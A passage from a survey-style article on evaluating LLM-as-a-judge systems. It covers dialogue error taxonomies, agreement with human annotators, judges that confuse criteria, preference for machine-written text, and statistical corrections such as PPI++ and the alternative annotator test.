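| Ignores the user | 61.6 | 24.9 | 170 | 696 |
| Repeats earlier information | 58.7 | 32.9 | 129 | 148 |
| Violates common sense | 55.6 | 34.9 | 333 | 219 |
| Irrelevant | 54.3 | 40.6 | 261 | 543 |
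| Lacks empathy | 51.5 | 26.6 | 231 | 396 |
| Contradicts the user | 48.8 | 18.6 | 151 | 79 |
| Contradicts itself | 44.3 | 20.7 | 101 | 250 |

People agreed with each other most about empathy and factual errors, and least about contradictions, which they can notice only if they remember earlier messages. GPT-3.5 did much worse than people on every label.

The researchers also report accuracy, which makes the model look much better because self-contradictions are rare. The model's accuracy on self-contradictions is 83.0% and the second human's is 93.1%, but a judge that never flagged one would be right about 94% of the time.

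The prompt asks about one behaviour and one message at a time. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to label a whole conversation, it often labelled only some of the messages. The guidelines and worked examples had been written for people. The researchers had to rewrite the guidelines, and the examples made the results worse.

The researchers read the model's reasoning in 40 disagreements for each behaviour. They attributed 23% of the mistakes to ignorance of ordinary human experience, 14% to losing track of earlier messages and 14% to stretching the definition of the behaviour. In one conversation, the chatbot says it has never heard of a singer and soon afterwards calls her album amazing, but GPT-3.5 did not flag the contradiction. Current models are far better at keeping track of a conversation, so such mistakes should be much rarer now. Stretched definitions may be a more persistent problem,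 because newer models also departed from their guidelines when marking errors in data reports.

### Soda-Eval

In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to assess 122,648 replies in 10,000 everyday dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written. For each reply, GPT-4 listed the issues, explained them and gave a rating from 1 to 5. This cost just under one cent per reply, compared with an estimated 30 cents for a human annotator.

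The taxonomy has ten categories. The main ones are coherence (contradicting or ignoring earlier messages), common sense, repetition, engagement and fluency. Mendonça and colleagues added some of the others because GPT-4 kept reporting issues that were not on the original list. For example, the creators of the dialogues had randomly swapped many characters' names to make the dialogues more diverse, and GPT-4 flagged the resulting mismatches between names and pronouns. Putting such reports in separate categories allows users of the data to filter them out.

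GPT-4 found no issue in 74.6% of the replies. The most common problems were coherence, in 6.9% of replies, and engagement, in 6.5%. Reply A would fall under engagement, which covers replies that lack an expected behaviour or emotion. Most of the replies GPT-4 put in this category were unhelpful or unspecific, such as "ok" or "sure". Whether "sure" is a fault depends on the conversation, and Mendonça and colleagues concede that people might accept some of these replies.

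#### Did people agree with GPT-4?

Three annotators per reply checked GPT-4's findings on 200 replies. They accepted 86% of the findings on average, but individual rates ranged from 77% to 91%, and Cohen's kappa between annotators was only 0.359. Checking GPT-4's findings is also an easier test for the model than comparing them with a list the annotators had written independently.

An example in the paper shows that a coherence error can be debatable. A woman worries that she won't find a new job that pays as much as her current one, then adds that her current job doesn't pay very well. GPT-4 marked this as a contradiction and rated the reply 2, but both statements can be true, because a badly paid person may still fear earning less.

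Among replies flagged for issues, the researchers used only the first in each dialogue, because annotators had trouble judging a reply that followed faulty ones. For example, if a chatbot says it has a dog and later says it has never owned a pet, a third message about walking the dog agrees with one statement and contradicts the other. This difficulty rarely arises in translation.

In a second check, five annotators rated 100 replies, then saw GPT-4's list of issues and could change their ratings. Their average correlation with the group's mean rose from 0.75 to 0.86. They changed ratings only for replies in which GPT-4 had found an issue, and mostly lowered them. Mendonça and colleagues think the list helped people notice problems they had missed. It may also have led them to accept problems that weren't there.

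#### Can smaller models find the same issues?

The researchers also tested smaller models. For the replies in the 200-reply sample that had issues, the table shows how often a model's explanation mentioned every issue GPT-4 had found.

| Model | All categories | Without engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 64% |
| Phi-3-mini | 27% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 68% |
| Phi-3-mini, trained on Soda-Eval | 49% | 77% |

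The models were mostly right when they did report an issue, but they missed many problems of engagement, coherence and common sense. Problems of engagement alone roughly halved their success. Engagement also depends most on taste, so the smaller models' standard may simply have differed from GPT-4's.

Training Phi-3-mini on GPT-4's labels made its ratings agree much more with GPT-4's, but hardly changed their agreement with human ratings. Its Pearson correlation with GPT-4's ratings rose from 0.33 to 0.63, while its correlation with human ratings went from 0.53 to 0.51 on one older dialogue benchmark and from 0.35 to 0.36 on another. Those benchmarks contain replies from much weaker chatbots, which may hide some of the benefit of the training.

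### Errors that the taxonomy leaves out

A fixed list of errors also goes out of date. When Mendonça and colleagues read 100 of the GPT-3.5 dialogues themselves, they found almost no irrelevant replies, although irrelevance had been one of the main faults of older chatbots. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) therefore presents a system that can recognise types of error it was never trained on. A language model summarises the dialogue, focusing on signs of trouble. Two smaller networks then turn the dialogue and the summary into numbers, and an algorithm groups similar cases. If a group matches no known type of error, a language model writes a definition for it.

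The researchers tested how well their system, GPT-4o and others could name the type of error in a reply. They withheld a quarter, half or three quarters of the error types from training. Every test case contained an error, so the results don't show how often a system would report an error in a reply that has none.

| Data and share of types withheld | GPT-4o, other types | GPT-4o, withheld types | New system, other types | New system, withheld types |
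|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Eval, 25% | 47% | 25% | 46% | 68% |
| ABC-Eval, 75% | 32% | 49% | – | – |
| Soda-Eval, 25% | 33% | 0% | 41% | 39% |
| Soda-Eval, 75% | 19% | 31% | – | – |

Petrak and colleagues argue that LLMs struggle to detect errors their instructions don't specify. The results with a quarter of the error types withheld fit this claim, but with three quarters withheld, GPT-4o did better on the withheld types than on the others. The results support the simpler conclusion that GPT-4o was poor at naming dialogue errors in general.

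The Soda-Eval figures are especially odd because GPT-4 assigned the labels, yet a closely related model reproduced at most a third of them. Much of this disagreement may come from unclear boundaries between categories. For example, a character who forgets what was just said could be incoherent, lacking in common sense, or both.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and stronger ones would probably do better. But the problem is unlikely to have disappeared, since GPT-5 was only modestly accurate when Ramnath and colleagues had it look for errors in summaries of conversations.

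### Customer-service chatbots

When a chatbot has a definite job, such as changing a booking, a reader of the full conversation can usually tell whether it did that job. Customer satisfaction is harder to judge. In *Measure only what is measurable*, van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2025) question the common assumption that a transcript contains enough information to measure satisfaction.

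If a customer presses four buttons in a chatbot and gets the right answer, the transcript contains no errors, but it doesn't show whether the customer was pleased or had spent ten minutes looking for a way to reach a human. Van Miltenburg and colleagues propose that researchers work out how rich a conversation has to be before they apply a given measure to it, considering the conversation's length, the form of the replies and how freely the customer can write. For conversations that fall short, Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend a questionnaire. A company could also have its chatbot apologise or wish the customer a good day, since the reply may show how the customer feels.

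Their paper offers an argument but no experiment. If they are right, the limit applies to holistic ratings as much as to error marks, because an LLM judge reads the same transcript to produce either.

### Stories

Fiction has even fewer fixed standards for marking errors, so an annotator has to work out what the writer was attempting before calling anything a mistake. A talking dog is an error in a news report but normal in a fairy tale. A repeated sentence may be a refrain, and a contradiction may be a hint that the narrator is lying.

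There is little direct evidence on marking spans in fiction. The closest study, Dou and colleagues' Scarecrow, covers continuations of news articles. For stories, the available figures mostly show how far people agree on broader verdicts. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* collects several of these figures from earlier studies, and *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) adds another.

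| What people judged | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Plot structure and pacing, pass or fail | Three experts per story, 48 stories | Kappa 0.39 for each |
| Character, pass or fail | Same | Kappa 0.31 |
| Coherence and exposition, pass or fail | Same | Kappa 0.27 for each |
| Characters' motives in very short stories | Crowdworkers | Alpha 0.24 to 0.31 |
| The emotion in each sentence of a tale | Three annotators | Alpha 0.39 |
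| Coherence, realism and plot completion, yes or no | Three annotators, 50 machine-written texts | Mean kappa 0.22 |

The first five rows come from *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026). Even experts who only had to pass or fail a story on its coherence agreed with each other less than the annotators who checked GPT-4's findings in dialogues did. Asking the experts to highlight the words that make a story incoherent would give them another way to disagree.

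A judge can still score well under these conditions. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation*, the automatic judge matched the majority verdict of three annotators 83.0% of the time, while the annotators themselves matched it 75% to 87% of the time. This comparison favours the annotators, because each of them helped to form the majority. But their figures imply that they split two to one on at least half of the verdicts, and in those cases replacing one annotator could have reversed the majority verdict.

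On stories, OpeNLGauge, which lists errors before grading, did worst at judging how surprising the ending was. This may be because a story can lack surprise without containing a faulty passage to list.

### Why conversations fail and why texts succeed

The case for error marking is strongest when failures are common. Finch, Finch and Choi (2021), in *What Went Wrong?*, trained a model to estimate how much each exchange in a conversation contributed to the user's overall rating. They trained it without ratings of single exchanges, yet its estimates agreed with experts' judgments. Users' overall ratings therefore contain information about particular exchanges, which a developer needs to find in order to repair a chatbot.

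The chatbots in the ABC-Eval study violated common sense in 15% to 20% of their messages, or two or three times per conversation. Because these failures were so frequent, it is unsurprising that their rate predicted users' opinions.

Better chatbots make fewer errors for a judge to mark, so ties between error-free replies become as much of a problem as ties between error-free summaries. GPT-4 found no issue in about three quarters of the Soda-Eval replies, which GPT-3.5 generated. The share should be considerably higher for 2026 chatbots.

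The difference between a good text and a merely faultless one is easiest to see in literature. For *Pron vs Prompt* (2024), six critics and literary scholars judged 60 texts by the novelist Patricio Pron and 60 by GPT-4. They found Pron's texts more original, more attractive in style and more suitable for an anthology, and thought he had a voice of his own. Newer models might do better. But an annotator checking GPT-4's texts against a list of errors would have had no particular words to highlight for a missing voice.

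One remedy is to label strengths as well as errors, as ABC-Eval does with empathy and follow-up questions. An annotator could then credit Reply B for its specific suggestion as well as mark the wrong date. Turning such labels into one number would require deciding how many good suggestions make up for a wrong date, and Finch and colleagues don't attempt this. They recommend asking people to rate the whole conversation for overall quality, and also using the behaviour labels to find out what a chatbot does well or badly.

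## Whether the marked errors measure quality, and how to check with few labels

A judge can mark real errors and still measure quality wrongly. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A developer repairing a summariser needs correct marks, while a buyer choosing between two summarisers only needs the better one to score higher. Validity, or how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, therefore has several parts, and any one can fail while the others hold. The table gives an invented case for each.

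| What should hold | A case in which only this fails |
|---|---|
| The error taxonomy covers what matters | A judge finds every factual error but has no category for missing content. All the systems in the test cover the main points equally well, so its scores and ranking look right. A new system that leaves out the main points would get a perfect score. |
| Scores for individual texts follow human judgment | A judge overlooks errors at random. Averages over a thousand summaries rank the systems correctly, but the score of any one summary is unreliable. |
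| Different aspects stay apart | A judge records half of all factual errors as grammar errors of the same severity. The totals don't change, but the developer works on the wrong problem. |
| The ranking of systems is right | Scores follow human judgment closely over all the texts together, but the judge is slightly too lenient with one system, which overtakes a better one. |

The first requirement is hard to meet. Even ABC-Eval's 16 behaviours left most of the variation in users' ratings of chatbots unexplained.

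### How agreement with people varies by task

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) combines 20 existing sets of human judgments into a benchmark called JUDGE-BENCH. Eleven models made the same judgments, usually with the instructions given to the human raters. The models gave only a rating or a label and did not mark errors.

The table shows some of the results. The last column is an estimate of how closely one person's answers match the combined answers of all the raters.

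| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Best of six models | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Quality of recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.54 | – |
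| Dialogue (Topical-Chat) | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| English–German translation, 2020 | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| English–German translation, 2023 | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.23 | – |

How hard the task is for people doesn't explain these differences. Single raters did about as well on Topical-Chat as on NewsRoom, but GPT-4o's correlation was less than half as high on Topical-Chat. The two translation rows also show that a good result on one dataset may not hold on another, even for the same task and language pair.

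All the models agreed more closely with non-experts' ratings than with experts' ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features, which LLMs also pick up easily. The expert and non-expert datasets also cover different tasks, so expertise may not be the only cause.

The variation persists with newer models. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. A model replaces one of three annotators, and it passes if the three labels then agree nearly as well as before. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination.

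Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. All 11 text models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness, where Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered agreement from 0.31 to 0.06. Omar and colleagues conclude, as Bavaresco and colleagues did two years earlier, that researchers need to test a judge on their own task.

### Judges that mix up criteria

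*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that when GPT-3.5 rated SummEval's summaries, its scores for one aspect sometimes followed human ratings of a different aspect more closely than those of the same aspect. Its scores for the four aspects also resembled each other much more than the human ratings did.

The researchers had GPT-4 damage 1,000 good texts in 18 ways, each meant to harm one aspect of quality and leave unrelated aspects unchanged. Human annotators checked a sample. When they used the most detailed definitions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases. The table shows the drop in the average scores GPT-3.5 gave after four kinds of damage.

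| Damage | Grammar | Coherence | Informativeness | Absence of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Statements that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A missing sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

A false statement lowered the grammar score three quarters as much as it lowered the score for contradictions, although the grammar was fine. Deleting a sentence had almost no effect, even on informativeness. GPT-4 detected the intended damage better but also changed unrelated scores more.

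Hu and colleagues also tried a remedy based on MQM, in which the model first listed the problems that fell under the criterion and then rated the text according to those problems and their severity. Neither this nor their other remedies had a generally significant effect.

The model still generated the final score itself. If code calculated each score from the errors marked in that category, a false statement could lower the grammar score only if the judge labelled it a grammar error. Judges and people often disagree about categories, so this would probably reduce the confusion but not eliminate it.

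Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may separate the criteria better, but results still varied by aspect in 2025. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tested whether six models could replace SummEval's expert raters. Most passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency, the two aspects closest to the errors that translation judges mark.

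### Doubts about SummEval's ratings

Problems with the human ratings may partly explain why the results are uneven. SummEval matters more than most datasets because researchers used it to test many of the judges described earlier, including G-Eval and OpeNLGauge.

*SummEval* (2020) collected ratings from both crowd workers and experts, and reports that the crowd workers tended to give a summary similar ratings on every aspect, even where the experts saw differences. So people mix up criteria too, and comparison with crowd ratings could make a judge that does the same look better than it is.

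The experts agreed with each other fairly well, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.74, but their ratings are unevenly distributed, which can make a poor judge look good. Suppose experts give 90 of 100 summaries a 5 for fluency. A judge that always answers 5 will match them 90% of the time without identifying any bad ones.

Calderon and colleagues found a similar anomaly. Mistral 7B's ratings correlated only 0.12 with the experts', compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet Mistral scored higher than GPT-4o, 0.62 to 0.48, on their own measure, which is the probability that a judge's rating is at least as good as a randomly chosen expert's. They attribute this partly to the imbalance. They also warn that models may have seen SummEval in training, because it is public and widely used.

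A model can do much better once it learns how the experts use the scale. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed Calderon and colleagues' test on SummEval as a whole. With four examples, GPT-4o-mini beat 77% of the experts on average in repeated samples. Calderon and colleagues think the examples brought its distribution of scores closer to the experts'. This helps to predict ratings, but it doesn't show that the model became better at noticing faults.

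Other datasets may be no better. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a survey in which only 7 of 71 papers on human evaluation of summaries described any quality control. More careful annotation can't resolve every disagreement, because some texts have several defensible ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that merging such ratings into one "correct" answer can lead researchers to choose a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen with another method.

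### A preference for machine-written text

If a judge favours text that sounds like an LLM, it will be unfair to human writers and perhaps to systems with an unusual style. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine small models choose between human and machine summaries of about 100 words. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. They rarely chose the human summary. Most also chose the machine summary more often when it shared fewer words with the human one, even when the model that wrote it had only a billion parameters.

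These results don't establish a bias, because nobody asked people which summaries they preferred, and the human ones may have been worse. Half of the articles came from the CNN and Daily Mail collection, where Huang and colleagues found that some human summaries contained details their articles didn't support.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared the preferences of people and five LLM judges on one feature of style, markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Across 30 pairs of texts with and without this formatting, four of the judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did, while GPT-4o's choices were close to people's. The sample is small, but gaps of that size are hard to explain as a difference in readability.

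Other features may also have an effect. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers preferred LLM-written research papers, which were shorter and had a more varied vocabulary than human-written ones.

The problem affects translation as well. Freitag and colleagues found that the automatic metrics of 2020 agreed much less with human scores once the texts included human translations. In JUDGE-BENCH, all the models agreed with people less on machine-written text than on human-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues see this as a sign of bias, but lower agreement doesn't show which way the judges erred.

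Error annotation should offer some protection against a judge favoring text that resembles its own, because the judge has to point to an error in a human summary before it can deduct points. But the judge could still overlook more errors in the text it favors. Researchers could test this by inserting the same errors into human and machine summaries and comparing how many the judge finds in each.

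### When the worse system looks better

A judge can rank two systems in the wrong order if it finds a different share of each system's errors or adds a different number of false alarms. In an invented example, System A makes 2.0 errors per summary. The judge finds 40% of them, which is 0.8, and adds 0.3 false alarms, for a total of 1.1. System B makes 1.5 errors per summary. The judge finds 60% of them, which is 0.9, and adds 0.4 false alarms, for a total of 1.3. System A therefore appears better, although it makes more errors. Judging more summaries won't correct the ranking, because the bias stays the same.

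This can easily happen if System A writes fluently and its errors are subtle, while System B makes obvious mistakes with numbers.

von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, found this kind of bias in xCOMET, using Chinese–English data from WMT's 2023 evaluation. xCOMET had a high segment-level correlation with human scores, at 0.65. But an xCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average MQM score of −5.2 for the best translation system and −10.2 for the worst. The metric therefore moved the worst system from 15th place to 12th, and it also swapped the top two.

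The choice of systems in a test can hide such problems. A few very bad systems are easy to rank last, and *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that these outliers often make a metric look more trustworthy than it is.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which two LLM judges both ranked two models in the wrong order. The judges graded answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

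### Why agreement doesn't prove that the errors are real

Most studies compare a judge's score with a person's overall rating, but a high correlation between the two can't show that the marked errors exist. Suppose three summaries contain one, two and three errors, and the judge marks one, two and three passages, all of them correct text. The number of marks would track quality perfectly even though every mark is wrong. A real judge could come close to this if it first assessed the text as a whole and then marked enough faults to justify that assessment. Results from Hu and colleagues make this plausible, since GPT-3.5's scores for separate aspects seemed to reflect one overall assessment.

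Nor does a low correlation show that the marks are wrong, since the ratings may depend on things other than errors.

Another common shortcut is to use a strong LLM's labels as the standard. This is circular, because the judge and the LLM may miss the same errors. If a text collection contains 100 errors and both models find the same 60, they agree perfectly while missing 40. In Soda-Eval, for example, training Phi-3-mini on GPT-4's labels brought its judgments closer to GPT-4's but hardly any closer to people's.

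The danger is greatest where the judge lacks the knowledge it needs. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tests how well LLM judges recognise correct answers, using 1,200 human-labelled answers. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, the judges did badly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, but they agreed much more closely with the human annotators when given good answers written by people.

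This problem is especially likely with chatbot replies, because the judge often has nothing to check them against. If two models have both learned that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 instead of 1889, neither will mark the wrong date as an error, and their agreement will look like evidence that the date is right.

Human labels can also lose their independence. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Experts should therefore mark errors before seeing the judge's list. They can check the list afterwards for errors they missed, as long as the researchers keep both sets of marks.

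### Correcting the counts with an expert sample

A small set of expert annotations can reveal a reversal like the one between System A and System B. An expert marks the errors in a random sample of each system's summaries, and the researchers calculate the judge's precision and recall on that sample. They can then correct its counts for all the summaries:

corrected count = judge's count × precision ÷ recall

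| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's count per summary | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Precision | 0.8/1.1 = 73% | 0.9/1.3 = 69% |
| Recall | 40% | 60% |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected with pooled rates | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The last row uses the same precision (71%) and recall (49%) for both systems, calculated from equal numbers of summaries. Using the same values multiplies both counts by the same factor, so it cannot correct the order of the systems.

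Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With 50 summaries from each system, the expert would find about 100 errors by System A and 75 by System B. The 95% confidence intervals for recall would run from about 30% to 50% for A and from 49% to 71% for B. If the precision were known exactly, the corrected counts could still be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.6 errors per summary for A and from 1.3 to 1.8 for B. These ranges overlap slightly, so 50 summaries per system would be evidence for the right order but not enough to confirm it.

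The correction also treats the expert's marks as complete. The English–Russian study showed that even careful experts miss many errors, so some of what is counted as the judge's false alarms may be real errors. The correction also can't reveal problems that the taxonomy leaves out.

#### Yes-or-no judgments

If the judge only decides whether a summary contains an error, researchers can use the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of faulty summaries that it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound summaries that it doesn't flag:

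true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 38% of summaries, the estimate is (0.38 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.40.

The formula can give impossible answers when the rates are inaccurate. If the same judge flagged only 5% of summaries, the estimate would be −7%. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For its film catalogue, the paper estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

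The rates must also apply to the texts being judged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 recognised when two review comments were similar with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The sample contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, but the researchers applied the same rates to such pairs, an assumption they call plausible but untested.

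Fiedler's biology comparison shows that correcting two models' results with one set of rates can badly distort the comparison. Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and using the same rates for both increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 to 33.0 points. Separate rates removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model did better.

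Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all texts − judge's average on the sample)

When the judge is poor, the weight λ is small and the estimate stays close to the human average. The same arithmetic works for error counts. Suppose an expert finds an average of 2.1 errors per summary in a sample from System A, while the judge finds 1.2 per summary in that sample and 1.1 per summary across all of System A's summaries. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2.1 + (1.1 − 1.2) = 2.0 errors per summary.

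In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each system, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the rates are high or differ between systems. PPI++ needs new human labels for every system, and a corrected average can't show which marks in a particular summary are right.

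### Inserting known errors

Researchers can estimate recall with less labeling by inserting errors into good summaries. They run the judge on both versions and count how often it marks the altered passage but not the original one. If it finds 45 of 50 wrong numbers but only 10 of 50 false causes, they know it will undercount false causes. Inserting the same kinds of error into summaries from different systems also shows whether the judge misses more errors in one system's summaries than in another's. Researchers can also check, as Hu and colleagues do, whether scores for unrelated aspects stay the same.

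Testing a judge on inserted errors can't show how many false alarms it raises on real output, or how often each kind of error occurs there. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the judge works, while a low rate on obvious errors is good evidence that it doesn't.

### The alternative annotator test

Even a competent annotator disagrees with others, so it is hard to say how high a judge's agreement with people should be. Calderon and colleagues solve this by comparing the judge with individual annotators. Their test needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 texts. With three experts who count the errors in 100 summaries, it works like this:

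1. Set one expert aside. For each summary, check whether the judge's count or this expert's count is closer to the counts of the other two. If the others counted 2 and 3, the judge 3 and the expert 5, the judge is closer.
2. Calculate how often the judge is at least as close as the expert, and how often the expert is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the expert's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 20 percentage points for experts and 10 for crowd workers. The judge beats the expert if its own share is still significantly higher.
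4. Repeat this for the other two experts, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts, which means two out of three.

The allowance is generous enough that a judge that is at least as close 70% of the time can beat an expert who is at least as close 75% of the time. Passing therefore means the judge is an acceptable substitute for one more annotator, though it may be slightly worse.

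Comparing counts has the same weakness as comparing scores, since the judge could mark the wrong passages and still get the count right. But Calderon and colleagues allow any measure of similarity for free-text answers, so researchers could use span F1 to compare the marked passages.

The version by Omar and colleagues doesn't need the same people to label every text. It repeatedly draws three human labels per text, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, a judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth. On SummEval, where human agreement was 0.60, this means agreement may fall by at most 0.04. With the standard prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.65 and passed, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54 and failed. In simulations with 100 texts, the test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the human annotators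 and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

Passing the test means little when people hardly agree, because even a model that answers at random can pass if human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum agreement of 0.2. Some error categories, such as "misleading" in data reports, don't reach that level.

Passing on a mixture of systems also doesn't show that the judge treats each system equally. As Omar and colleagues point out, the test can't detect errors that the judge and the annotators share. If they all follow a taxonomy with no category for missing content, the judge can pass even when many summaries leave out the main result.
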